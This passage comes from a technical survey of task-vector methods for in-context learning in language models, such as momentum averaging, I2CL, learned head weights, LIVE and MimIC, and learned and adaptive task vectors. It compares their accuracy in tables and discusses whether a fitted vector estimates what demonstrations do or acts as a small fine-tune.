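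With seven vectors, this version of momentum always produces the same weighted sum. The last vector has a weight of 1.14, the two before it have weights of −0.36 and −0.11, and the other four have small positive weights. If the noise at each arrow were independent, the sum's noise variance would be about 1.5 times that of a single vector, while the plain average's would be one seventh. A common variant also multiplies each new change by 0.5, which halves the step and lowers the variance to about half that of a single vector. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the official code or try both versions.

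### How much the refinements help

Li and colleagues tested the refinements on 12 tasks with ten-shot prompts, scoring only the first token of each answer. Their main comparison uses six of these tasks: antonyms, English-to-French translation and four kinds of factual knowledge. These are the average accuracies, with every vector injected into zero-shot prompts:

| Model and tasks | No vector | Task vector | Averaged | Averaged, with momentum | Few-shot prompting |
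|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 6 tasks | 0.3% | 53.7% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, all 12 tasks | 0.2% | 69.4% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, 6 tasks | 3.0% | 35.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-J, all 12 tasks | 5.2% | 41.4% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, 3 tasks | 0.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, 3 tasks | 1.0% | 58.5% | 62.9% | 65.5% | 76.9% |

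Averaging provides most of the improvement in every row. Momentum adds 1.3 points on the six main tasks in Llama 2 7B but lowers the average on the other six by 0.7 points. The function vector scores 22.8% on the main tasks in Llama 2 7B, well below the plain task vector.

Injecting the refined vector into prompts that still contained the demonstrations helped much less. With momentum, accuracy on the six main tasks was 73.8% in Llama 2 7B and 57.4% in GPT-J, about 1.5 points above ordinary few-shot prompting for both models. The zero-shot version's main practical benefit is speed, since it ran about three times as fast as few-shot prompting.

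The vector also works outside the arrow format. When asked "What instrument did X play?", with a musician's name in place of X, Llama 2 7B gave the expected answer within five tokens 8.7% of the time without a vector and 67.3% of the time with one.

Averaging may help less with text classification. Kwon and colleagues re-tested the averaged state vector, without momentum, on eight classification tasks and five models. Its average accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below to 2.4 points above that of a plain task vector.

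### Noise reduction or optimization

The results for individual tasks help explain why averaging works. This table shows the mean zero-shot accuracy of Llama 2 7B over five random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Task vector | Averaged | Averaged, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 56.2 ± 2.8 | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 60.4 ± 0.7 |
| English to French | 63.2 ± 3.6 | 66.5 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 1.8 |
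| Person to instrument | 61.8 ± 8.4 | 67.4 ± 2.6 | 68.7 ± 1.6 |
| Person to occupation | 27.9 ± 15.2 | 42.7 ± 4.2 | 45.6 ± 5.9 |
| Product to company | 55.5 ± 20.1 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 71.3 ± 3.6 |
| Landmark to country | 57.8 ± 26.3 | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 77.7 ± 1.8 |

The three tasks with the largest spread also gained the most from averaging. On landmarks, the single vector evidently worked well for some prompts and badly for others, and averaging nearly eliminated the bad cases. Across the six tasks, averaging reduced the typical standard deviation from 12.7 to 3.7 points, and momentum reduced it to 2.6. In GPT-J, the typical standard deviation fell from 8.4 to 3.3 and then to 1.7.

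Much of this noise seems to come from the dummy query. Li and colleagues varied the dummy query and the demonstrations separately, with 100 versions of each, and found that accuracy depended more on the dummy query. Averaging over seven arrows also averages over seven different query words, which should reduce the effect of any one of them.

The state vector comparisons don't include a task vector averaged over seven separate prompts. That baseline would show whether the earlier arrows contribute anything beyond extra samples. Without that result, the main argument for using the earlier arrows is that they require no extra forward passes.

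The evidence for optimization is weaker. Li and colleagues replaced momentum with three other standard training algorithms and measured average accuracy in Llama 2 7B:

| Algorithm | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 65.2% | 72.2% |
| Adagrad | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Adam | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| RMSprop | 0.8% | 1.5% |

All three alternatives divide each coordinate's step by a measure of how much that coordinate has changed before. A coordinate that hardly changes between arrows can therefore take as large a step as one that changes a lot. In ordinary training, the next gradient can correct a bad step, but here there are only six changes, all computed in advance, so the error remains.

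In a preprint, Li and colleagues suggested that this failure reflected a discrepancy between state vectors and parameters trained by gradient descent. They dropped that sentence from the final version and instead attributed the failure to the short history and unsuitable settings. The settings must have been at least part of the problem. These algorithms add their step to the averaged vector, so a small enough learning rate would have left accuracy close to 63.9%.

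The failure therefore does not clearly refute the analogy, but the success of momentum hardly supports it, since continuing a trend would have the same effect. Momentum also gave no average improvement when Li and colleagues applied it directly to task vectors in a preliminary experiment, which they suspect was because those vectors were too noisy.

A later method, *Iterative Vectors*, keeps the analogy and, without backpropagation, repeatedly refines "meta-gradients" taken from activations. It reports significant improvements on various tasks with four models, but better accuracy alone can't show that the refined quantities are gradients.

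### Combining up to 100 demonstrations

Li and colleagues' last refinement, divide-and-conquer aggregation, is for sets of demonstrations that are too long for one prompt. With 100 demonstrations in groups of ten, it works like this:

1. In each group, pick one demonstration at random and use its input as the dummy query. Extract a state vector from the group.
2. Build a new prompt from the ten chosen demonstrations, this time with their outputs, and add another dummy query.
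3. Run this prompt, replacing the attention outputs at each demonstration's arrow with the state vector of its group.
4. Extract the final state vector at the last arrow.

The last arrow can then attend to ten arrows that each carry information from a whole group. The simpler alternative is to average the ten group vectors.

With 10 demonstrations, both methods did worse than ordinary few-shot prompting, but they improved as the number rose to 100. Divide-and-conquer was worse than averaging at first, probably because 10 demonstrations form only one group, so the new prompt contains a single demonstration. With many demonstrations, it did better than averaging.

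Word pairs usually don't require either method, because 100 pairs are less than a thousand tokens and fit in one prompt. Grouping makes more sense for longer inputs, such as the news articles in AGNews, or for a model with a short context window. Averaging the group vectors is easier to implement and a sensible first choice when there are only a few groups.

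## Fitting vectors and scales by gradient descent

The estimators so far combine activations by fixed rules. The methods in this section instead keep the model's weights frozen and use gradient descent to fit the injected vectors, or their scales, so that the model does well on training examples. Some of these methods still build the vector from demonstrations and fit only its scales. The learned task vector, by contrast, uses no few-shot activations, so it may be closer to a very small fine-tune than to an estimate of what demonstrations do.

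### Fitting only the scales

I2CL uses the update formula from the first section. In every layer and at every token of the query, it combines the demonstrations' average attention and MLP outputs, $\bar a$ and $\bar m$, with the query's own outputs. Attention and MLP each have a scale $\lambda$ for the average and a scale $\beta$ for the query's output. Training changes only these four scales per layer, or 128 numbers in Llama 2 7B. Every $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and every $\beta$ at 1. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct labels:

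$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log P(y \mid x, \bar a, \bar m, c)$$

Here $c$ is the set of scales and $S$ is the same set of demonstrations that supplied the averages, so the method needs no extra data. In their I2CL experiments, Li and colleagues used five demonstrations per class on most tasks. For a two-way sentiment task, that means fitting 128 numbers to ten sentences.

To make the scales more robust, they add random noise to the hidden state twice in every layer during training:

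$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\|h\|\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ holds D independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\gamma = 0.001$. This is more noise than it seems. With D = 4,096, $\eta$ has a length of about 64, so each addition is about 6% as long as the hidden state. The fit makes 100 passes over the demonstrations and takes one or two minutes on an A100 graphics card.

These are the average accuracies of Llama 2 7B on nine classification tasks when Li and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

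| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No injection | 58.13% |
| Full method | 75.12% |
| Averages added with positive scales, β fixed at 1 | 63.63% |
| Weights λ and 1 − λ, then one overall scale | 71.39% |
| Injection at the last token only | 66.75% |
| Injection at the first token only | 62.14% |
| Injection at a random token only | 59.86% |
| Attention outputs only | 66.97% |
| MLP outputs only | 70.27% |
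| Hidden states instead of component outputs | 56.80% |
| No noise during fitting | 72.23% |
| Ten times the noise | 40.53% |

Simple addition achieves only about a third of the full method's gain. This may be partly because it increases the offset that all prompts share, as adding a raw mean of hidden states does. Weights that sum to 1 leave the offset unchanged. The unrestricted formula can also subtract the average, and the fitted scales are negative in some layers.

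In the ablation with ten times the noise, each added vector is about 64% as long as the hidden state, which probably explains why accuracy falls below the level without injection.

#### What the scales contribute

Fitting the scales seems to provide most of I2CL's benefit. Kwon and colleagues tested the method with its default, unfitted scales on eight of the same nine tasks. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and by only 1 point in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 17 points for the fitted version in Llama 2 7B. The averages still matter, since replacing them with random noise lowered accuracy to 34.61%.

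The averages seem to carry mostly the format and the kind of text, while the mapping from inputs to labels seems to enter through the scales. Using random labels to compute the averages made little difference, but using them to fit the scales made the method perform much worse. Shuffling the words of each demonstration or leaving out the template made the averages less useful.

This would also explain why the scales are reusable. Li and colleagues fitted them on one set of demonstrations, then recomputed the averages from five new sets with little loss of accuracy. The scales therefore need to be fitted only once per task, even if the demonstrations change. In another test, they used the worst of 20 groups of demonstrations for few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting lost about 7 points with that group, while I2CL lost only 0.5.

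Similar tasks also end up with similar scales. The scales for the two-way film-review datasets SST-2 and MR almost coincide in a t-SNE plot. Starting from the scales and averages of related tasks and then fitting again raised accuracy from 39.12% to 43.24% on SST-5, a five-way sentiment task. The gain on MR was about 2 points, less than the standard deviation across seeds.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same few examples in three standard ways. LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, averaged 73.15% with 4.2 million parameters. IA3, which learns multipliers for activations, averaged 73.00% with 262,000. Prompt tuning, which learns artificial input tokens, averaged 54.94%. I2CL averaged 75.12% with 128 scales, which makes it competitive with LoRA and IA3. Its lead is too small to show that it is better, because results on individual tasks often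 vary by several points between seeds.

### Weighting every attention head

A function vector gives every selected head a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, after testing each head on its own. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, fit a weight for every head at once. In each layer they add the vector

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

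where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the head's mean output over few-shot prompts. This resembles the distributed function vector, which also returns each head's mean to its own layer. Here, though, the weights can take any value, so a head that suppresses the right answer can receive a negative weight. Heads that work only in combination can both receive large ones.

For language tasks, training minimizes the negative log-probability of the correct answer $y$ on shuffled-label prompts $\tilde p$:

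$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[-\log f(\tilde p \mid v_1, \dots, v_L)[y]\big]$$

For GPT-J, the method fits only 448 weights, but Saglam and colleagues trained them on 10,000 samples per task for about 120,000 steps of 256 prompts each. That is about 31 million prompts for one task, whereas ranking GPT-J's heads by AIE took about 200,000 forward passes for 18 tasks. They acknowledge that the method can be slow and needs a lot of data. A smaller training budget might well be enough for so few weights.

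The table gives zero-shot accuracy on some of the 15 tasks. The "best extracted vector" is whichever of the function vector, in-context vector, state vector and task vector scored highest on each task.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | Best extracted vector | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2.3% | 35.2% | 46.4% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 40.2% | 53.5% |
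| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Landmark to country | 0.0% | 60.9% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| Synonyms | 1.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Finding the location in a sentence | 6.6% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 27.3% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 6 points. Learned weights did best on every task except finding locations. The comparison mainly shows the value of supervised training, because the extracted vectors had no comparable training on labelled examples.

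Sentiment is an odd case because the learned weights raised accuracy from 74.6% to 94.5% with five-shot prompts, apparently also with shuffled labels, but reached only 10.9% zero-shot. Every training prompt already showed the format and the permitted labels, so the vector never had to supply them.

#### Tests on numerical functions

Saglam and colleagues also tested small GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained from scratch to do regression in context. A prompt lists inputs and outputs of a random function, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$, and the model predicts the output for a new input. For linear functions, training prompts contained only about 40 examples. The model's position encodings, which represent each token's place in the prompt, are untrained beyond that length, and its predictions get worse on longer prompts.

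If a vector encodes the task, it should keep the predictions accurate on these longer prompts. In-context vectors made the predictions worse, and function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions. Head weights fitted on prompts of 56 examples largely preserved the model's accuracy on prompts of up to about 100 examples.

The learned weights also kept the model's final hidden states closer to their distribution at the longest trained length. For linear functions with 101 examples, Saglam and colleagues measured a divergence from that distribution of 1.10 with no vector, 0.65 with a function vector and 0.30 with weights fitted at 101 examples.

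These models have 96 heads, each with one weight. LoRA trained about 196,000 parameters on the long prompts without a notable improvement. Saglam and colleagues conclude that their vector works by encoding the task, not by fine-tuning. In support of this, the same 96 weights serve a whole class of functions, so they can't store the coefficients of any one function. But LoRA may have been unable to repair the position encodings, as Saglam and colleagues suggest. The examples also remain in the prompt, so the vector might only compensate for the untrained positions while the model still works out the function from the examples.

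### Training against the few-shot output

I2CL and the learned head weights both use correct answers as the training target. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's own few-shot output. It applies this to visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Demonstrations take more computation in this setting because each one includes an image.

Their learnable in-context vector consists of a vector $v_\ell$ and a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer. The model adds $\alpha_\ell v_\ell$ to the hidden states of the query's tokens. For IDEFICS-9B, this makes 131,104 trainable numbers. Each training step has three parts:

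1. Put 32 randomly chosen demonstrations before a training question, and record the model's output probabilities $q$.
2. Run the question without demonstrations but with the vectors added, and record the output probabilities $p$.
3. Adjust the vectors and weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - w \log p(y)$$

The first term measures how far $p$ is from the few-shot output. The second is the usual loss on the correct answer $y$, weighted by $w$. Since the demonstrations change from question to question, gradient descent fits the vectors to what the sets of demonstrations have in common rather than to the quirks of any one set.

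The two terms can conflict. Suppose the few-shot prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong answer 0.3. If the vector raises the correct answer's probability to 0.99, the label loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01, but the matching loss rises from 0 to 0.78. Matching preserves the few-shot prompt's uncertainty and mistakes, which label training penalizes.

Peng and colleagues compared the two targets on VQAv2, a general set of visual questions, and OK-VQA, whose questions also need outside knowledge. They trained the vectors on 8,000 question-answer pairs from each dataset.

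| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or vector | 29.25% | 30.54% |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.18% | 48.48% |
| Task vector | 43.68% | 32.68% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 41.64% | 43.96% |
| Trained on few-shot output only | 54.76% | 46.94% |
| Trained on both | 58.54% | 50.08% |

Training vectors to match the few-shot output gave higher accuracy than training them on labels, by 13 points on VQAv2 and 3 on OK-VQA. One likely reason is that a full set of output probabilities contains more information per example than a single correct answer. Accuracy was slightly below few-shot accuracy with matching alone, and rose above it when labels were added to the training.

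Even with a weak target, when training used only one demonstration per question, the combined method's vectors reached 56.84% on VQAv2, compared with 51.39% for one-shot prompting. Labels probably explain part of this gain, and averaging over many random demonstrations may explain the rest.

At inference, the vectors need about a twenty-fifth of the computation of 32-shot prompting, but fitting them requires many training examples. On VQAv2, about 700 training pairs were enough to approach one-shot accuracy, but exceeding 32-shot accuracy took about 4,000.

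Jiang, Fu and colleagues retested the method with 1,000 pairs in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025). It scored 53.71% on VQAv2 and 46.05% on OK-VQA, both below 32-shot prompting. LoRA scored slightly higher on the same data, at 55.60% and 47.06%, but used almost 200 times as many parameters. LoRA had scored far below the method in the original comparison, but Peng and colleagues had applied it only to the model's output layer.

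Jiang and colleagues' own method, MimIC, trains a vector for each attention head, varies that vector's strength with the query, and matches the few-shot hidden states in every layer instead of only the final output. It also keeps a loss on correct answers. MimIC reached 59.64% and 52.05% with the same 1,000 pairs, and 200 pairs were enough to beat 32-shot prompting on both datasets.

### Training a vector on labels alone

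*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* describes the simplest method. Training starts with an arbitrary vector $v$ of D numbers, adds it to the last token's hidden state at one layer of a zero-shot prompt, and minimizes

$$-\log p(y \mid x, v)$$

The procedure uses no demonstrations or few-shot activations. Training runs for at most 10 rounds of 100 examples each and ends early if validation accuracy stops improving. The antonym task used 240 word pairs for training and 160 for validation.

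Learned task vectors injected at layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B averaged 83.49% over seven tasks, slightly above few-shot prompting and more than twice the score of a patched task vector or a function vector. They also worked at late layers and at other token positions, where extracted vectors mostly fail.

The method resembles fine-tuning so closely that fine-tuning is the natural baseline. This comparison used SST-2, with the vector added at layer 0 and similar numbers of parameters for all three methods:

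| Method | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned task vector | D | 92.89% |
| LoRA, rank 1, first layer only | 2D | 91.63% |
| Prefix tuning, length 2, first layer only | D | 85.67% |

Prefix tuning adds trainable keys and values that the model can attend to as if they belonged to earlier tokens. The scores come from 872 test sentences, so the lead over LoRA is 11 answers, which is within sampling error. LoRA was also much smaller than usual. The result shows that one vector can do about as well as other fine-tuning methods of the same size on an easy task, but not that it can replace ordinary LoRA.

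#### How the model uses the vector

An attention head multiplies the hidden state of each token it attends to by a value matrix $W_V$ and then an output matrix $W_O$. Together these are called the head's OV circuit, and they determine what the head copies from a token. When $v$ is added at the last token, a head in the next layer writes an extra term

$$c\, W_O W_V v$$

where $c$ is the attention that the last token pays to itself. This ignores normalization and any change in the attention weights. The residual stream also carries $v$ onward, so heads in later layers can pick it up too.

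To test whether this route explains the vector's effect, the researchers computed $W_O W_V v$ for every later head, summed the results, rescaled the sum to the length of $v$ and injected it in place of $v$. In Llama3.1-8B, the sum recovered much of the accuracy gain. A similar reconstruction from the MLPs recovered far less. But the attention reconstruction failed in three of the eight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B).

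Ablations gave more consistent results. In all eight models, removing the 10% of later heads with the greatest estimated influence on the correct answer hurt accuracy far more than removing random heads. Many of these influential heads lie just after the injection layer, and they attend more than usual to the last few tokens, where the vector is.

The vector's effect also passes through the later layers almost linearly. On SST-2, the researchers fitted a matrix $W$ so that the change in the final hidden state was approximately $Wv$. They then used $W$ to construct a new vector

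$$v' = W^\top(u_{\text{positive}} + u_{\text{negative}})$$

where each $u$ is the direction that raises the score of that label. At most layers, $v'$ worked about as well as the trained vector after rescaling to the same length.

$W$ can be split into a rotation and a stretch. The rotation matters most for vectors injected early, turning them toward the label directions. Vectors injected late already point that way, so later layers mainly stretch them. This explains why early vectors project onto seemingly random words, while late ones project onto words related to the task.

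The formula for $v'$ treats the two labels alike and contains no obvious rule for telling a good review from a bad one, yet $v'$ still works. On SST-2, the learned task vector may therefore do little more than make the model answer "positive" or "negative", with the model's existing ability to classify sentiment determining which.

A transfer test supports the same conclusion. The vector for SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46.21% on RTE, a similar task with the same label words, and close to zero on the other five tasks. RTE has only two labels, so 46% is no better than guessing. The vector apparently transferred the label words without the ability to choose between them.

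### An estimate or a small fine-tune

An estimate has something to be right or wrong about, in this case the effect of the demonstrations on the model. A fine-tune only has to lower its loss. The fitted methods differ both in what they take from demonstrations and in what they train toward:

| Method | Taken from demonstrations | Numbers fitted | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2CL | Mean attention and MLP outputs | 128 in Llama 2 7B | Correct labels |
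| Learned head weights | Mean output of every head | 448 in GPT-J | Correct answers |
| Learnable in-context vector | Output probabilities | 131,104 in IDEFICS-9B | Few-shot output and correct answers |
| Learned task vector | Nothing | 4,096 in Llama3.1-8B | Correct answers |

A learned task vector can reasonably be called a fine-tune. Adding the same vector for every query is equivalent to adding a bias term to one layer at the last token, and the loss doesn't use demonstrations. The vector also outperforms few-shot prompting on average, which an exact estimate of the few-shot effect couldn't do because it would reproduce the few-shot errors.

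The argument for calling the fitted vector an estimate is that a single vector can't plausibly teach the model French from a few hundred word pairs, so it must be activating an ability the model already has, much as demonstrations do. Learned task vectors also behave like extracted ones in some ways. For example, adding the vectors for "translate into French" and "give the feminine form" produced a vector that did both, with higher accuracy than few-shot prompting.

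But two interventions can activate the same ability in different ways. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that on SST-2, learned vectors move hidden states toward those of few-shot prompts on three measures: whether the state decodes to the correct label, how much higher the correct label scores than the wrong one, and how closely the state aligns with the label words. Any successful fine-tune should also improve these measures, so they can't distinguish between the two views.

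#### Whether training finds the same vector

If training recovered one true task representation, it should produce nearly the same vector every time. The researchers trained five vectors for each of seven tasks and found that vectors for the same task were more alike than vectors for different tasks. Same-task vectors were strongly similar in the Llama 2 models but only moderately similar in Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B.

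A related experiment found less agreement between trained and extracted vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained to give a codename, such as "City 12345", the meaning of a real concept, such as London. The obvious way to extract a vector for this is to subtract the codename's activation from the real concept's activation, and the result works well in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this extracted vector, and those from different random seeds also differed appreciably from one another. Evidently, several different vectors can have the same effect, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a trained vector matches what the model computes from a prompt.

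#### Whether the training target matters

Training on the few-shot output seems to bring the model closer to its few-shot state. Peng and colleagues measured how each vector shifted the hidden state at the first answer token, and compared the direction of that shift with the direction of the shift caused by 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2, the cosine similarity was 0.74 for their vector, 0.49 for a task vector and close to zero for an in-context vector. They didn't report the figure for vectors trained on labels alone, which would have been the most useful comparison.

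Even after this kind of training, the hidden states remain far from those produced with demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues measured the distance between hidden states with and without 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2, it averaged 43.0 with no vector, 33.8 with the learnable in-context vector and 30.2 with MimIC. MimIC surpassed few-shot accuracy even though about 70% of the original distance remained. Some of that distance may reflect details of the particular demonstrations, which no general vector should reproduce. Measuring the distance between hidden states under two different 32-shot prompts for the same question would show how much.

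The clearest evidence on training targets comes from weight updates rather than vectors. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) fine-tuned models with LoRA on the same examples they used as demonstrations. Training on labels produced attention outputs that differed considerably from the few-shot ones, especially in the middle layers. They also trained models to reproduce the few-shot attention outputs directly, and the resulting weight changes were almost orthogonal to those from training on labels.

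Matching also improved accuracy when data were scarce. With four examples of SST-2, Qwen3-4B scored 65.2% after training on labels, 82.7% after training on attention outputs, and 90.4% after training on attention outputs and then labels. Few-shot prompting scored 85.4%. It is unclear whether matching attention outputs is better than matching the final output. In a smaller test with Llama models, attention outputs were the better target for SST-2 and the final output was better for grade-school mathematics, but results varied widely between runs.

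Mishra and colleagues trained many more parameters than a single vector has, so their result may not apply exactly here. But it shows that label training and demonstrations can lead to similar answers through different internal changes. Given this and the variation between seeds, a vector trained only on labels is better described as a "small fine-tune". I2CL is a mixed case because its directions come from demonstrations but its scales, which seem to supply the mapping, come from labels.

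Kwon and colleagues propose checking how faithful a vector is by measuring the average KL divergence between the few-shot output and the output with the vector, the same quantity that Peng and colleagues minimize. The check needs no test labels. For four kinds of vector on four classification tasks, accuracy was usually higher when the divergence was smaller, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. However, none of those vectors was fitted to labels. For a label-trained vector, accuracy can keep rising while the divergence grows, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.99.

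The queries that few-shot prompting gets wrong are especially useful for telling a faithful estimate from a successful fine-tune, because the estimate should repeat many of the wrong answers and the fine-tune should correct some of them. Someone studying how demonstrations work needs a faithful estimate and should train on the few-shot output. Someone who only wants accuracy can train on the labels, or on both the labels and the few-shot output, but should also try LoRA on the same examples.

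## Computing the vector from the query

Most estimators produce one vector and inject it whatever the query. This assumes that demonstrations change the model's state in much the same way whether the query is "big" or "early". Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, write the assumption as a sum:

$$h \approx \mu + \theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{token}}$$

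Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state, $\theta_{\text{task}}$ is the task's contribution and $\nu_{\text{token}}$ is the current token's. The sum has no term for the interaction between task and token, so if it is accurate, one vector can replace the demonstrations for every query. Otherwise, the right vector depends on the query.

### A task vector as a single demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* argues that injecting a task vector is like giving the model one demonstration blended from the original ones. If so, a single vector can't represent some tasks.

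The argument uses simplified transformers with linear attention, where each input $x$ and output $y$ is a vector and the task is a matrix that turns one into the other. From several demonstrations, an attention layer in effect estimates this matrix as a multiple of

$$\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

A task vector supplies only one blended input $\bar x$ and one blended output $\bar y$, so the estimate becomes the rank-one matrix $\bar y \bar x^\top$. For a query $q$ it returns $(\bar x \cdot q)\,\bar y$, so the query can change the length and sign of the answer but not the line it lies on.

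For example, suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Keeping them separate gives the first matrix below, and blending them equally gives the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first has rank two and swaps the coordinates correctly. The second turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), which points halfway between the two right answers. No other blend works either, because a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if both lie on the same line, so $y = cx$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$.

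The test for this failure in a real model mixed tasks with their inverses. A mixed prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to switch the case of each letter. Each table cell gives few-shot accuracy, then task-vector accuracy, for LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
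| Present to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% / 73% |
| Copying | – | – | 100% / 98% |

On the letter task, the vector usually gives the right letter, but about half the time in the wrong case. The French result is harder to interpret because few-shot prompting also does badly on the mixture.

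The failure is clear, but the rank explanation is less certain. Taken literally, it implies that a rank-one map would also fail at ordinary translation, since it would send every English word to the same line. Yet task vectors work fairly well for translation, presumably because the later layers can already produce French and the vector only has to trigger that ability. A simpler explanation is that a mixed prompt gives a vector somewhere between "uppercase" and "lowercase", much like the mixed-task prompts discussed earlier. Such a vector doesn't determine which rule applies to a new letter. Antonyms and copying would not have this problem because the same rule works in both directions.

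Using more vectors helps a little. In LLaMA 13B, replacing the states of all five arrows in four-shot prompts with a task vector from a different prompt raised accuracy on the mixed tasks from 67.2% to 72.5%. Replacing only the last arrow's state raised it to 70.4%.

Another option is to use the local task vectors described earlier, one at each demonstration's label. The last token can then attend more to whichever vector suits the query. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested this in LLaMA 7B on a task where the model labels random strings by whether they have more than five characters. Accuracy was 80% with demonstrations, 56% with a single averaged vector and 65% with one vector per demonstration. Averaging the separate vectors within a prompt lowered accuracy from 65% to 39% on this task, and from 81% to zero on antonyms.

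The single vector probably did worse partly because of how it was tested. Zheng and colleagues patched it into zero-shot prompts, where the model often failed to produce a label, but they patched the separate vectors into prompts that still contained demonstrations with random labels, which show the format.

### Tasks with several parts

Most of the tasks above have one-word answers. For a broader test, *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each. The instructions come from Alpaca, a collection of written requests and responses, and two Qwen models generated the examples. The tasks range from classifying headlines to rewriting sentences with hyperbole.

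Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so a language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. Tikhonov and colleagues extracted each vector from a seven-shot prompt in Llama-3-8B and patched it into a zero-shot prompt. Layer 15 worked best in a subset of 1,000 tasks, but its average correctness score was still below 3. Format scores were consistently higher, so patching in the vector often led the model to give the right kind of answer without getting it right.

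The task vector worked well on some tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or putting it in the imperative, but failed completely on others where demonstrations worked. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with a task vector repeated the items in different orders, whereas with demonstrations it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. The scores come from one model and one automatic judge, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

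Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that many of the failures involve composite tasks, with a different vector for each part. They tested this by having the model convert descriptions of cars into structured records of each car's color, city and model. While the model wrote each record, they replaced its current layer-15 state with a state from the corresponding point in a demonstration's record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 cars.

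| Next token | No vector | One task vector | Vector for that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for the field names are weak evidence, because "color" comes next in the demonstration too and the patched state may just contain that word. The rows for the values are more convincing. In one case, the state came from just before "green" in the demonstration, and the model wrote "red", the color of the new car, so the state acted as an instruction to give the color.

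The standard task vector had almost no effect here, but it was applied only once, at the arrow before the record began. The result shows that the useful vector changes as the output progresses, but not that it must also vary between cars, since the same state can retrieve different colors from different descriptions.

### Fitting a map from queries to vectors

*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes generating a new vector for each query. Kwon and colleagues compute their linear task vector from the query with a single matrix, which they fit without gradient descent.

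Let $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ be the last token's final-layer state for query $x$ alone, and $h_{\text{icl}}(x)$ the same state when demonstrations precede the query. The ideal vector to add is the difference between them, but computing it exactly would require running the demonstrations every time. The method instead learns to predict the difference from $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$:

1. Choose a set of labelled demonstrations, 30 in the main experiments, and 256 unlabelled queries.
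2. Run the model on each query twice, once alone and once after the demonstrations.
3. Collect the zero-shot states as the columns of a matrix $H$, and the differences $h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}}$ as the columns of a matrix $Y$.
4. Find the matrix $W$ that best predicts $Y$ from $H$.
5. For a new query, run the zero-shot prompt and add $v(x) = W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to the final state, just before the model turns it into token probabilities.

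Step 4 is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large entries in $W$ to ordinary least squares:

$$\min_W\; \|Y - WH\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2$$

The solution has a closed form:

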